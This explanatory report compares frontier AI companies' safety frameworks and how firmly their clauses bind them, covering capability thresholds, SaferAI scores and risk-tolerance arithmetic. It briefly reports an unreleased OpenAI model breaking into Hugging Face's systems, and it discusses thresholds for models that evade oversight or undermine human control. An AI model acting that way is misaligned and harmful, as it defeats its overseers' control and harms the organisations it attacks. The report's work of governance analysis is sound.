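# How AI safety frameworks decide which precautions are mandatory and which are optional

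## What a safety framework is and how it sets requirements

A safety framework is a document in which an AI company states how it will test its most capable models for severe dangers, and which precautions it will take as those dangers grow. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has a Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind has a Frontier Safety Framework. All three apply to frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time. They cover a narrow set of risks, chiefly help with chemical and biological weapons, large-scale cyberattacks, and AI systems that speed up AI research or escape human control. Other harms fall under separate company rules.

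Companies write their own safety frameworks. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that twelve companies published or updated one in 2025. It adds that most risk management of this sort is still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to write some of the practices into law.

### Where the documents came from

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea in 2023, and the first company piloted it that September, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay by one of the people who developed and pitched the idea with METR, says the first aim was to create "forcing functions", pressures that make a company do work it might otherwise put off. If a company has publicly declared that training a model with certain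 abilities is unsafe until certain protections exist, it has a strong reason to build those protections early.

Anthropic was the first company to publish such a policy, on 19 September 2023, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* by the research organisation GovAI. A later edition, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), summarises the original as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless Anthropic had measures in place to keep the risks below acceptable levels.

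A forcing function is different from a public commitment. A forcing function succeeds if the company hurries to build safeguards, even if it later moves the deadline, whereas a public commitment fails as soon as the company trains the model without them.

OpenAI followed in December 2023 with its first Preparedness Framework, which it called "a living document" in a report on its voluntary commitments (OpenAI, 2025). Google DeepMind released version 1.0 of its framework on 17 May 2024.

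That same month, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI Seoul Summit, an international meeting on AI safety, and four more joined later. According to METR, the signatories agreed to publish protocols explaining how they will evaluate their models for severe risks and how they will limit those risks through information security, deployment safeguards and accountability practices.

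The Seoul commitments turned publishing a safety framework from the habit of a few laboratories into a loose expectation for the industry. In December 2025 METR counted twelve companies with a published framework, so at least eight of the twenty signatories had none that METR recognised. Signing also did not settle what a framework had to contain. METR found thresholds of dangerous capability in nine of the twelve frameworks, all except those of Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA. Cohere's framework, for instance, deals with malware, child sexual exploitation and discriminatory outputs, and has little to do with catastrophic risks.

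### One requirement, step by step

Most frameworks rest on an if-then rule. If a model can do a certain dangerous thing, the company must have certain protections in place before going further. The standard example is a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon, and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out the full rule for this case.

The "if" is a *capability threshold*, a described level of dangerous ability that triggers further precautions when a model reaches it. For example, a model reaches one of OpenAI's thresholds, labeled High, when it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. A novice is anyone with a basic relevant technical background. "Counterfactual" means help beyond what that person could have got from unlimited use of the tools available in 2021. A model may therefore reach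 this threshold even if it offers no more help than a rival's current chatbot.

OpenAI then evaluates the model with automated tests that cover five stages of making a biological weapon, from the first idea to release, and include questions about troubleshooting laboratory work. It also tests whether the model can use outside tools, for example to order precursor materials online. An attacker would try to get round the model's refusals, so OpenAI tests a version that almost never refuses and gives it the best supporting software available. The company still treats the result as a lower bound on the model's abilities, since people may later find better ways to draw them out. If the automated tests leave doubt, OpenAI can order a "deep dive", such as a study in a working laboratory.

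Staff then compile the results into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, an internal body of OpenAI leaders. Each automated test has a score, set beforehand, that indicates the model may have crossed the threshold. The group weighs all the evidence, including how sound the tests were, and may find that the model has crossed the threshold, find that it has not, or ask for more research.

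When a precaution becomes mandatory depends partly on how a company handles uncertainty. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models in 2025 with additional safeguards because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices. OpenAI took the same approach to hacking ability, announcing in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a critical level in Astra, a model then in development. In these cases, doubt was enough to trigger the precaution. A company that waited for proof could adopt the same threshold but act on it much later, or never.

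Once a model has crossed the High threshold for biological and chemical weapons, OpenAI requires *safeguards*, measures that lower the risk. Security controls must protect the model during development, because anyone who stole its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) could run it without restrictions. Protections against misuse must be ready before external release. For each way the harm could happen, OpenAI picks a safeguard, a method of measuring how well it works, and a required level of effectiveness. The company might train the model to refuse dangerous requests even when users try to trick it, monitor use closely enough to stop an attacker in time, or give access only to people it trusts.

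Safeguards never remove all risk, and the risk that remains is called the *residual risk*. OpenAI's staff assess it in a Safeguards Report, and the advisory group decides whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. How strict this requirement is depends on what "sufficiently minimize" means. When OpenAI announced the current version of the framework in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), it promised stronger requirements for what the phrase means in practice. A critic replied in the post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the sections on safeguards generally don't specify a level of assurance, so the document "isn't much of a commitment".

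The critic overstates the case slightly, because the framework does bind OpenAI to a procedure consisting of a report, a review and a finding. But the criticism is fair when applied to the finding itself. An outsider could check whether the report exists, but "sufficiently minimize" gives no figure to check the finding against.

In the last step, the advisory group can recommend deployment, ask for further evaluation of the safeguards, or call for stronger ones. OpenAI's leadership then accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

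Other companies apply the same logic to the same danger with different wording. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets the threshold at a model that can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to "create/obtain and deploy" chemical or biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. Anthropic responds by maintaining or improving a package of protections it calls ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3). The package includes access controls for trusted users, security measures, and classifiers, which are programs that screen what users ask and what the model answers.

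Under Google DeepMind's version 3.0, as METR quotes it, a model reaches the threshold if it helps people with low to medium resources in a way that adds expected harm "at severe scale" compared with a world without generative AI. Microsoft uses graded risk levels, rating a model high risk if it gives a medium-skilled person meaningful help with a known weapon, and critical if it significantly lowers the barriers for a low-skilled person.

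Because of these differences, a model that could help a novice produce a dangerous agent, but not use it as a weapon, might cross OpenAI's threshold and stay under Anthropic's. Two companies can therefore both say they require safeguards for "bioweapons capability", test similar models, and reach opposite conclusions about whether the requirement applies.

### Terms for reading the clauses

OpenAI defines *severe harm* as an outcome that kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or that costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. It says it set the bar this high so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size. Anthropic instead uses the term "catastrophic risk" and gives examples without figures, namely existential threats or the fundamental destabilisation of global systems.

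A definition of harm sets how bad an outcome has to be, but not how likely it may be before the company holds back. A company's *risk tolerance* is the most risk it says it will accept. A complete statement of it would include both a probability and a severity, such as a one-in-a-million yearly chance of a thousand deaths. OpenAI's definition gives only the severity. *Marginal risk* is the risk that a model adds beyond what other available models and tools already create. It depends heavily on which models and tools are used for comparison, since the same model can add a lot of risk compared with the tools of 2021 and very little compared with those a rival released last month.

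Clauses also differ in how firmly they bind the company. A *requirement* is a precaution the company says it will take, either always or once a stated trigger is met. One example is OpenAI's misuse protections for a model above the High threshold.

A *goal* is a precaution that the company aims for without promising to reach it. Anthropic publishes its goals in the Frontier Safety Roadmap and states that they are "not hard commitments". One entry, preserved in Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, was to build an internal method of finding jailbreaks, the tricks that get a model past its safeguards. By 1 January 2027, the method was to do at least as well as all the outside participants in the company's bug bounty combined. Anthropic said it had "moderate confidence" in reaching this goal and reported finishing early, on 6 October 2026.

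A *recommendation* is a precaution that a company advises in its framework, for itself or for the whole industry, without promising to take it. Since rewriting its policy in February 2026, Anthropic has kept its industry-wide recommendations separate from its own plans. One of these recommendations is that a developer "should make a strong argument" that its model will not make individuals and small teams significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm. Such an argument is close to a *safety case*, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system's risk is acceptable.

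Some clauses determine when others apply. A *stopping condition* is a stated circumstance in which the company must halt training, internal use or release until it fixes a problem. For example, if a model passes OpenAI's Critical threshold, the level above High, the company must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. A *competitor clause* makes a requirement depend on what rival developers do. *Internal deployment* is the use of a model inside the company that built it, before or without public release. Rules that take effect only at release don't cover this use.

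### The versions in force

Companies revise these documents often, so a claim about "Anthropic's framework" is unclear without a version number. Anthropic's own record (Anthropic, 2026) lists eight versions up to May 2026, and a ninth followed in July. Five of the nine date from 2026. The table shows where the three main companies stood in early December 2026.

| Company | Framework | Version | Date |
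|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy | 3.4 | 8 July 2026 |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework | 3.1 | 17 April 2026 |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework | 2 (under revision) | 15 April 2025 |

OpenAI's entry is the least settled. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, announced that the company would "evolve" the framework. By then, an unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Astra was showing signs of critical hacking ability. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) described the work as a rewrite already in progress. Two weeks later, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI was still judging Astra by the existing thresholds.

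OpenAI has a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework of 28 May 2026, which explains how the company's practices fit Californian and European rules. OpenAI (2026) says the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation". Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI, which are also on METR's December 2025 list, each have their own framework.

In the bioweapon example, OpenAI wrote the threshold, chose the tests, judged the residual risk and decided whether to release the model. It can also publish a new version of the framework with a different rule. The word "require" in such a document therefore shows what the company intended when it published, but doesn't by itself make a precaution mandatory in practice. Strict wording may even mislead readers. In its assessment of Anthropic's latest rewrite of its framework, GovAI concluded that being honest about constraints is better than keeping commitments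 that a company won't follow.

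## How to tell a requirement from a goal or a recommendation

Companies rarely mark which clauses of a safety framework bind them. In a single appendix, OpenAI sets out safeguards that a dangerous model must have, examples of safeguards the company could choose, and techniques that still need research. Five questions help a reader to separate them:

1. Is the verb "will" or "may"?
2. What triggers the clause?
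3. Does the company specify the measure, or only say that it will develop one?
4. Can an outsider tell whether the company has done it?
5. Does the clause cover use inside the company, or only release?

A clause's verb and any condition attached to it show whether it is a requirement, a goal or a recommendation. "Will" or "must" without a condition makes a precaution mandatory now, while the same verb with a condition makes it mandatory once the condition is met. Words such as "aim", "plan" and "expect" signal a goal, and "recommend", "should" and "may" signal a recommendation. The value of a requirement also depends on how specific it is, since a company can firmly commit to a measure so vague that nothing would count as breaking the commitment.

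### Verbs and triggers

xAI, which makes the Grok models, changed its verbs between two versions of its framework in 2025. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, compared the texts. In February xAI wrote that it "would" take various steps, and it committed to notify law enforcement "immediately". By August it was writing "may" throughout, including "we may notify". If an emergency arose and xAI told nobody, it would break the February text and comply with the August one.

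A condition later in the sentence can also weaken a firm verb. OpenAI writes that it "will work with third parties to evaluate safeguards", but only if it deems that a deployment warrants the test and if high-quality outside testing is available. OpenAI alone judges what a deployment warrants, so it is about as free as if it had written "may". "As appropriate" and "where feasible" usually have the same effect.

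The best triggers are events that people other than the decision-maker can recognise, such as a release, a date or a test score. The *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, describes two kinds of threshold that companies use in sequence. An "enabling capability" threshold marks an ability that could lead to extreme harm without more safeguards. An "acceptable training or deployment" threshold then determines whether training or deployment can go ahead. Tests can show fairly directly that a model has an ability, but someone has to judge whether a risk is acceptable, and it is usually the company itself that does so.

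Companies can also move a trigger. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the current version of the Google DeepMind framework, uses "alert thresholds" to warn that a model may soon reach a critical level of capability. When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google will assess how close the model is to the critical level and draw up a response plan. If Google finds that the risk is still acceptable and the critical level still distant, the plan may simply be to raise the alert threshold. This is sensible when a test has proved too easy, but it means that an alert guarantees an assessment and a plan, not additional precautions.

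### What the company will do, and who can see it

Some companies specify their security measures in detail and others barely mention them. Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework* describes the processes Amazon "will use" to manage severe risks. Stelling and colleagues found nearly three pages on security in it, including the encryption standard and the certification of the system that stores the keys. That is enough detail for an auditor to check Amazon's systems against the text. xAI wrote only that it had "implemented appropriate information security standards", which gives an auditor nothing to check.

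Often a company has not yet decided what the measure will be. Google says it may choose specific safeguards only when a model reaches the relevant capability level, in light of the threats at that time. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* noted that OpenAI had not yet specified its response for models above its Critical threshold. Clauses like these can be requirements, but they require a decision that the company will make later.

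Outsiders can most easily check promises to publish. OpenAI says that for major deployments it will publish the scope of its testing, the results in each risk category and its reasons for deploying the model, with redactions where necessary. Anyone can see whether it has done so, but the public can't check whether employees log in from managed devices with multi-factor authentication, which OpenAI also requires. Outside testers could help the public check such requirements if they were free to report what they found. But Stelling and colleagues gave all twelve companies 0% on committing to let outside evaluators write their reports independently and without suppression.

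Whether a clause covers internal use has mattered more since an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face's systems. In both Google's and OpenAI's frameworks, the answer can depend on the risk category. Google requires an acceptable level of residual risk from misuse before external deployment, but "not internal deployment or further development", reasoning that background checks and access restrictions already deal with misuse by insiders. For models that could automate AI research, it extends the requirement to "high-risk internal deployments". OpenAI requires safeguards against misalignment (the model pursuing aims its developers did not intend) before large-scale internal use of a model at its High level for hacking, but a model at the High level for AI self-improvement triggers only security controls.

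### Eight clauses, classified

The table applies the five questions to eight clauses. The clauses from Amazon, Microsoft, xAI and G42 (a technology group in the United Arab Emirates) come from Stelling and colleagues, who quote or describe framework versions published by 2025. The Meta clause comes from the second version of its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*.

| Clause | Trigger | Measure specified? | Can outsiders check? | Covers internal use? | Class |
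|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: "potential safeguards" against malicious users | High capability | Examples only | No | No | Recommendation |
| Google: a suite of safeguards that "may include" user verification and bug bounties | A misuse threshold | Examples only | In part, as bug bounties are often public | No | Recommendation |
| Google: "we aim to share relevant information" with governments | An unmitigated, material risk to public safety at a critical level | In part | Only the authorities | Yes, not tied to release | Goal |
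| Amazon: evaluators "will report to Amazon senior leadership" | A result above the critical threshold | Yes, with named recipients | No | Yes, not tied to release | Required on a trigger |
| Microsoft: new evaluations at least every six months | The calendar | The interval, not the tests | Only if Microsoft publishes them | Unclear | Required now |
| xAI: "we may notify" law enforcement | xAI's own judgement | Yes | No | Unclear | Recommendation |
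| Meta: "will publish a preparedness report" | A closed or open release | Yes, with listed contents | Yes | No | Required on a trigger |
| G42: "annual external audits to verify compliance" | The calendar | Yes | Only through the auditor | Unclear | Required now |

Strictly, a statement that uses "may" is not advice. But when Google lists user verification among the measures its safeguards "may include", it presents those measures as suitable for the purpose, which is close to recommending them. xAI's "we may notify" is weaker because it means only that xAI could do something it was already free to do, so classifying it as a recommendation is generous.

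Under OpenAI's framework, a model at the High level "must have safeguards that sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before release. That result is required on a trigger, but the "potential safeguards" for achieving it are recommendations. OpenAI lists them in tables of things that "could support" the claim that a model is safe enough, and warns that they are not a "definitive checklist". For example, the tables include verifying users' identities, but listing it there does not commit OpenAI to doing it. OpenAI does require the security practices it lists, which it introduces with "We will require the following practices". Any High model, including one still in development, must therefore have round-the-clock incident response and regular outside audits.

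Google's security levels are harder to classify. Their numbers come from a scale by the research organisation RAND that rates how well a company protects model weights. Google writes that it "recommends" a level for each critical capability, and describes that level as the minimum the whole field should apply. But security is also one of the conditions for accepting a model's risk. A model meets this condition if its protection reaches the recommended level, or if Google "otherwise" assesses the protection as adequate, for instance because it matches what other developers apply to similar models. Google therefore requires itself to find that security is adequate, but only recommends the numbered level. Even specialists can blur this distinction. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a member of GovAI, opens by saying that the company "commits to a higher security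 standard for misuse risks".

Meta says it "will publish" a report "in a timely manner" for each closed or open release, including in certain listed circumstances "as appropriate". The most natural reading is that "as appropriate" qualifies only the listed circumstances and that every such release needs a report, so the clause counts as a requirement. However, it sets no deadline and lets Meta redact trade secrets, although Meta promises to explain its redactions as far as it safely can. Meta will also regularly assess the catastrophic risk from using its models internally, but this rule is looser because Meta gives the authorities a summary only "as appropriate".

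"Expect" introduces a forecast, though it can be mistaken for a promise. In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it had no models at the Critical level and expected "to further update this Preparedness Framework before reaching such a level". On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, while the April 2025 framework was still in force. The forecast was wrong, but OpenAI broke no requirement, because it had never required itself to update the framework first.

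Finally, a company can make a firm rule outside its framework. In its post of 18 August 2026, OpenAI said it now required automated monitoring of every reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) and every evaluation in which a model at least as capable as its earlier Sol model uses tools. Previously it had monitored only the runs it considered riskiest. The new rule has a firm verb, a definite trigger and a specified measure, and it covers work inside the company, so it does better on those four questions than most clauses in the table. However, outsiders cannot check it, and anyone who studied only the Preparedness Framework would miss it because it appears in a blog post. OpenAI has also said that some of its internal practices go beyond what the law requires, and those too may bind staff without appearing in a public clause.

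### How SaferAI scored twelve frameworks

Stelling and colleagues, at the research organisation SaferAI, used a much longer checklist of 65 weighted criteria to score all twelve published frameworks. They published each of the 780 scores with supporting quotations, their reasoning and suggested improvements. The criteria come from an earlier paper by Campos and colleagues (2025), which adapts risk management from industries such as aviation and nuclear power to frontier AI.

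The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups. Risk identification covers how a company finds dangers and works out how they could lead to harm. Risk analysis and evaluation covers how much risk the company accepts and how it sets thresholds. Risk treatment covers safeguards and later checks that they still work, and risk governance covers who decides, who can object and who audits. Scores run from 0% for no mention to 100%, with 25% for limited information and 50% for a structured approach with important gaps. A phrase such as "we may consider" scored lower than "we will". One researcher first scored three of the groups and another scored governance, then two more reviewed every score for consistency.

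| Company | Overall | Governance | Treatment | Analysis and evaluation | Identification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | 41% | 21% | 26% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | 38% | 28% | 32% |
| G42 | 24% | 38% | 24% | 18% | 17% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | 20% | 27% | 23% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% | 27% | 21% | 22% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 25% | 28% | 13% | 7% |
| Amazon | 18% | 21% | 23% | 16% | 11% |
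| xAI | 16% | 16% | 5% | 21% | 22% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 23% | 14% | 11% | 14% |
| Magic | 11% | 10% | 8% | 14% | 12% |
| Naver | 10% | 18% | 8% | 7% | 7% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% | 12% | 5% | 7% |
| Median | 18% | 20% | 21% | 17% | 16% |
| Best of all peers | 54% | 75% | 54% | 39% | 47% |

The last row shows that a company would score 54%, three times the median, if it adopted the best practice found among its peers on every criterion. Stelling and colleagues take this as a sign that low scores may reflect what companies choose to adopt rather than what is possible.

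The figure is good evidence that companies can publish stronger clauses, because some already have. It is weaker evidence that one company could carry out all of them. For 16 of the 65 criteria, the top score belongs to a company outside the five that the study treats as leading developers (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta). Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that such companies may face less pressure to act on what they write, which makes ambitious wording easier for them. G42's third place also calls for caution because, as the study discloses, SaferAI helped write G42's framework.

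The low absolute scores are less damning because the benchmark describes practice in industries that have had decades to learn from accidents. Stelling and colleagues call it aspirational. Anthropic's score of 34% measures how fully its text describes the risk management that the criteria call for, not how many of its promised precautions Anthropic took.

### The finding on discretionary language

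According to Stelling and colleagues, most companies keep discretion over the most important decisions. Their frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" for significant actions, including pausing development. Executives usually have the final say, as they do at OpenAI.

Many companies also postpone choosing safeguards. In its 2025 text, Anthropic wrote of developing plans to audit its security program but did not commit to particular methods, and Google DeepMind described "iterative and flexible tailoring" of safeguards to each risk. Stelling and colleagues accept that this may be practical when the technology is uncertain, but object that outsiders cannot judge a safeguard before the danger arrives if the company has not yet chosen it. They conclude that the frameworks are better for improving a company's internal risk management than for holding it to account.

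The scores also suggest that uncertainty is a good excuse for safeguards against misuse but a poorer one for governance. The top score for misuse safeguards was 40%, compared with 74% for security measures. Security teams can borrow established methods from ordinary cybersecurity, but nobody has decades of experience in stopping people from persuading a model to help with misuse. In governance, combining the best practices would give a score of 75%, while the median was 20%. AI companies can copy the risk committees, risk officers and internal auditors that banks and nuclear operators have long had.

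### What the scores cannot show

The study scores companies on their public documents, not their conduct. A company with a detailed document scores well even if it ignores it, and one with excellent private procedures scores badly if its document is thin. Stelling and colleagues left out model cards (the reports published alongside individual models) and research papers, partly because large companies publish more of them and partly because a practice described in an old paper may since have stopped. This makes the comparison fairer but provides less evidence of what companies actually do.

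The scores also don't measure whether a precaution is any good. A company could earn a high score for defining a capability threshold clearly, even if the threshold is too high to catch a dangerous model before release. Scoring involves judgement too. The boundary between "partially addressed", worth 25%, and "moderately addressed", worth 50%, is not sharp, and Stelling and colleagues say that reasonable evaluators could disagree. They publish their reasoning, so readers can see where they disagree with it.

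Several of the texts are also out of date. The study covers version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, from before the company separated its own plans from its goals and industry recommendations. Meta replaced its framework on 8 April 2026, and Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) called the replacement a "more rigorous version". The old version, which SaferAI scored, applied its strictest measures only if a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. In the new version, the test is whether the model would "substantially contribute" to it, which a model can do even when an attacker has other options.

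Google DeepMind's April 2026 update changed less of what the study criticised. SaferAI had marked the company down for weakening "will be updated" to "may be updated" in the clause on safety cases, and the new version keeps "may". It also keeps the phrase "appropriate governance function", which replaced the names of three internal councils in 2025. The GovAI review credits the update with earlier thresholds and stronger security, but finds that the new governance section doesn't specify who can block a deployment and that the framework still relies on internal judgement.

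### Why two rankings disagree about Meta and Google DeepMind

SaferAI scores Meta just above Google DeepMind, at 21% to 20%. AI Lab Watch, which grades AI companies on their safety practices, scores Google DeepMind far above Meta, at 20% to 5%. The two projects measure different things. AI Lab Watch looks well beyond the frameworks, and Stelling and colleagues explain that such broader assessments give credit for things like safety research and model cards. Their own study counts only explicit commitments in the framework.

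Meta's wording helped it on that narrower test. It published concrete scenarios showing how a model could contribute to a catastrophe, which earned it 41% on risk modelling, the highest score of the twelve. It also gave more detail about monitoring models after release. Google DeepMind lost marks for phrases like "may be updated if deemed necessary", but it scored 27% on risk treatment to Meta's 20%, so the study does not show that Meta planned better safeguards overall.

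SaferAI's one-point gap is also too small to support a ranking. Raising a company from 25% to 50% on a criterion of average weight adds about 0.4 points to its total, so three such changes could put Google DeepMind ahead. The fifteen-point gap in AI Lab Watch's grades is harder to attribute to borderline judgements, but those grades measure the companies' wider conduct. SaferAI's scores are a better guide to what Meta has promised, though it would be best to check them against Meta's new text first.

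### Should companies keep their discretion?

The main argument for discretion is that the science is immature. Meta calls the evaluation of AI models "a nascent science" and declines to fix one set of tests for every model. Google says it cannot always anticipate which safeguards will suit models beyond the current frontier. A rule written too early can lock in a mistake. OpenAI used to judge its safeguards by running the capability tests again on the model with its safeguards in place. In 2025 it dropped this as a "flawed approach" and began to assess each safeguard separately. Under the old test, a model that refused the questions would look harmless even if a simple trick could restore its dangerous abilities. If OpenAI had permanently committed to that test, it would have had to keep using it despite the flaw.

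Rigid rules can also do more harm than good. Google recommends only a moderate level of security for models that greatly assist cyberattacks, because it expects automated defences and social adaptation to limit the damage if someone stole one. Stricter security would slow its research, and Google judges that slowdown "likely not warranted". Google may be wrong, but it could not act on this judgement if its framework required the same level of security for every danger. Companies may also respond to strict expectations by promising less. Stelling and colleagues concede that detailed commitments may expose a company to legal liability, though they regard this as part of the accountability that frameworks are meant to provide.

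But a requirement is a minimum, and a company can do more without the word "may". OpenAI added its monitoring rule within weeks of the Hugging Face incident without first rewriting its framework. The word "may" only adds the freedom to do something different or to do less. Doing something different is often reasonable, but companies are most tempted to do less just before a profitable release, when staff who want to keep a precaution need a clause to point to.

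One compromise is to fix the result and leave the method open. A company could promise, for example, that attempts to get round its safeguards will succeed less than 1% of the time, and then use whatever techniques achieve that. Stelling and colleagues offer this kind of threshold as an illustration, and no company scored above 10% for publishing one. OpenAI's procedure comes closest. It calls for an efficacy threshold for each safeguard, but OpenAI sets the thresholds separately for each deployment and gives no figures in advance. A fixed figure also depends on who is attacking. Safeguards that stop 99% of attempts by casual volunteers may stop far fewer by a determined expert, so the promise would also have to specify who the testers are and what time and tools they have.

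Stelling and colleagues also gave credit for independent audits on some criteria, even where the public commitment was loose. An auditor with access to the company can check what it did, so the company doesn't have to publish a rule for every case. This works only if the audit itself is a requirement. G42 commits to an audit every year, while OpenAI commits to outside tests of its safeguards only when it decides they are warranted.

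The scientific argument therefore justifies some of the weak wording, but not all of it. OpenAI can fairly call its anti-jailbreak techniques "potential safeguards" because nobody yet knows which of them will work. But the argument doesn't justify xAI weakening a duty to alert the police, or explain why Google stopped naming the councils that review its models.

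## How frameworks justify the precautions they require

The freedom to choose safeguards later would matter less if companies had to show that whatever they chose was strong enough. To show this, a company must describe how its model could contribute to a disaster, estimate how likely and how severe that disaster would be, and decide how much risk it will accept. It can then work out how capable a model must be before it needs extra safeguards, and how strong those safeguards must be to bring the remaining risk below that limit. Stelling and colleagues looked for these steps in all twelve frameworks and found that every one lacked some of them.

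### A worked example

Every figure in this example is invented. Suppose a company worries that someone will use its model to make and release a pathogen that kills 1,000 people. Its experts estimate a 1 in 500 chance of this each year if the company releases the model without protection. The company has already decided to accept a risk of no more than 1 in 10,000 a year for a disaster of this size.

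The unprotected risk of 1 in 500 is twenty times the tolerance of 1 in 10,000, so the safeguards must remove at least 95% of it. In general, the minimum share to remove is 1 − T/R, where T is the tolerance and R is the unprotected risk.

The same numbers determine the capability threshold, which is the level of ability at which R exceeds T. A weaker model that raises the risk to only 1 in 20,000 needs no extra safeguards. A careful company would set the threshold somewhat lower, because tests can miss abilities and models can improve between tests.

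Suppose one of the estimates is wrong by a factor of ten. An error in the probability changes R directly. An error in the severity changes T if the company wants to hold expected deaths constant. For example, if the company accepts a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of 1,000 deaths, it accepts 0.1 expected deaths a year. If the pathogen would actually kill 10,000 people, the company could accept only a 1 in 100,000 chance to keep expected deaths at 0.1.

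| Situation (invented figures) | Unprotected risk per year | Tolerance per year | Safeguards must remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original estimates | 1 in 500 | 1 in 10,000 | 95% |
| Attack ten times likelier | 1 in 50 | 1 in 10,000 | 99.5% |
| Attack ten times less likely | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 50% |
| Attack ten times deadlier | 1 in 500 | 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% |
| Attack ten times less deadly | 1 in 500 | 1 in 1,000 | 50% |

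Raising the requirement from 95% to 99.5% cuts the remaining risk by another factor of ten. If a company built for 95% and the attack was really ten times likelier, its risk would be 1 in 1,000, ten times what it had said it would accept. The safeguards would have to remove 99.95% if both estimates were too low, but the company would need no safeguards if both were too high, since the unprotected risk of 1 in 5,000 would already be below the tolerance of 1 in 1,000.

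Stelling and colleagues give two reasons for publishing a risk tolerance. A company that doesn't publish one still accepts some level of risk, but outsiders have to guess it from the safeguards. A published figure also makes it obvious when a company lowers its standards. In the example, moving the tolerance from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 would cut the required risk reduction from 95% to 50%.

### Threat scenarios and the size of the harm

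Companies are best at justifying the first steps of their reasoning. Meta starts with the outcomes it wants to prevent. For each one, it writes threat scenarios, lists the abilities that would let a model contribute to them, and designs tests for those abilities. One outcome is the spread of known, medium-impact biological or chemical weapons to people with low or moderate skills. In one scenario, a small group of such people becomes able to do complex laboratory work, helped by a model that can, among other things, explain technical material to non-experts. Meta withholds the detailed steps while it works out how to balance openness with security, so outsiders can follow the general argument but can't check whether the tests cover the steps an attacker would fail at without help.

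Loss of control is harder to treat this way because many of the possible harms are unforeseeable. Meta instead counts the failure of a control mechanism as an outcome in its own right. The two failures it names are losing the ability to evaluate a model's safety before deployment and losing the ability to monitor its behaviour in operation. Meta assumes that such a failure would eventually lead to catastrophic harm. This is a cautious way to deal with not knowing the probability of that harm, but Meta still needs to judge how likely the control failure is.

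The size of the harm is the easiest link to quantify, and xAI's figure has changed with each recent version. In its August framework, xAI (2025) focused on requests that posed a "foreseeable and non-trivial risk" of more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage. This nearly paired a probability with a severity, but "non-trivial" could mean 1 in 100 or 1 in a million. In December, xAI (2025) switched to the definition in Californian law, which sets a lower threshold of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The current framework (xAI, 2026) took effect on 30 June, and its risk-management chapter contains neither threshold.

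OpenAI now uses two thresholds for harm. Its Preparedness Framework covers harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal requirements, starts at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property losses from one incident. An attack that killed 200 people would therefore meet the threshold in the *Frontier Governance Framework* but not the one for severe harm in the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI calls its foundation.

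### Capability levels and the strength of safeguards

Google builds its framework around *critical capability levels*. It identifies the main foreseeable ways a model could lead to severe harm, then defines each level as the minimal set of abilities a model would need to do so in one of those ways. In April 2026 it added *tracked capability levels*, lower thresholds for harm that is "significant" but not "severe".

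Google has defined two tracked levels so far. A model reaches one if it helps people with low to medium resources enough to create a material risk of a significant chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack. The other covers stealth and situational awareness, meaning a model's ability to get around basic oversight and to find and use details about its own deployment. A model reaches this level if, without further safeguards, Google "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control".

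At a tracked level, Google must assess the residual risk and find it acceptable before external release. At the stealth level, it must also do this before high-risk internal uses. It doesn't have to produce a safety case, and it recommends no particular security level. Stelling and colleagues found that the previous version of the framework set no criteria for accepting risk at its misalignment levels, which Google had described as exploratory. Google can now accept risk at the stealth level if its safeguards are good enough, or if it judges the model very unlikely to have the tendencies that would make it dangerous.

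The tracked levels improve Google's framework by making its response more gradual. However, Google defines neither "significant" nor "severe" harm, so outsiders can't tell which category a given scenario falls into. That category determines whether a model needs a safety case.

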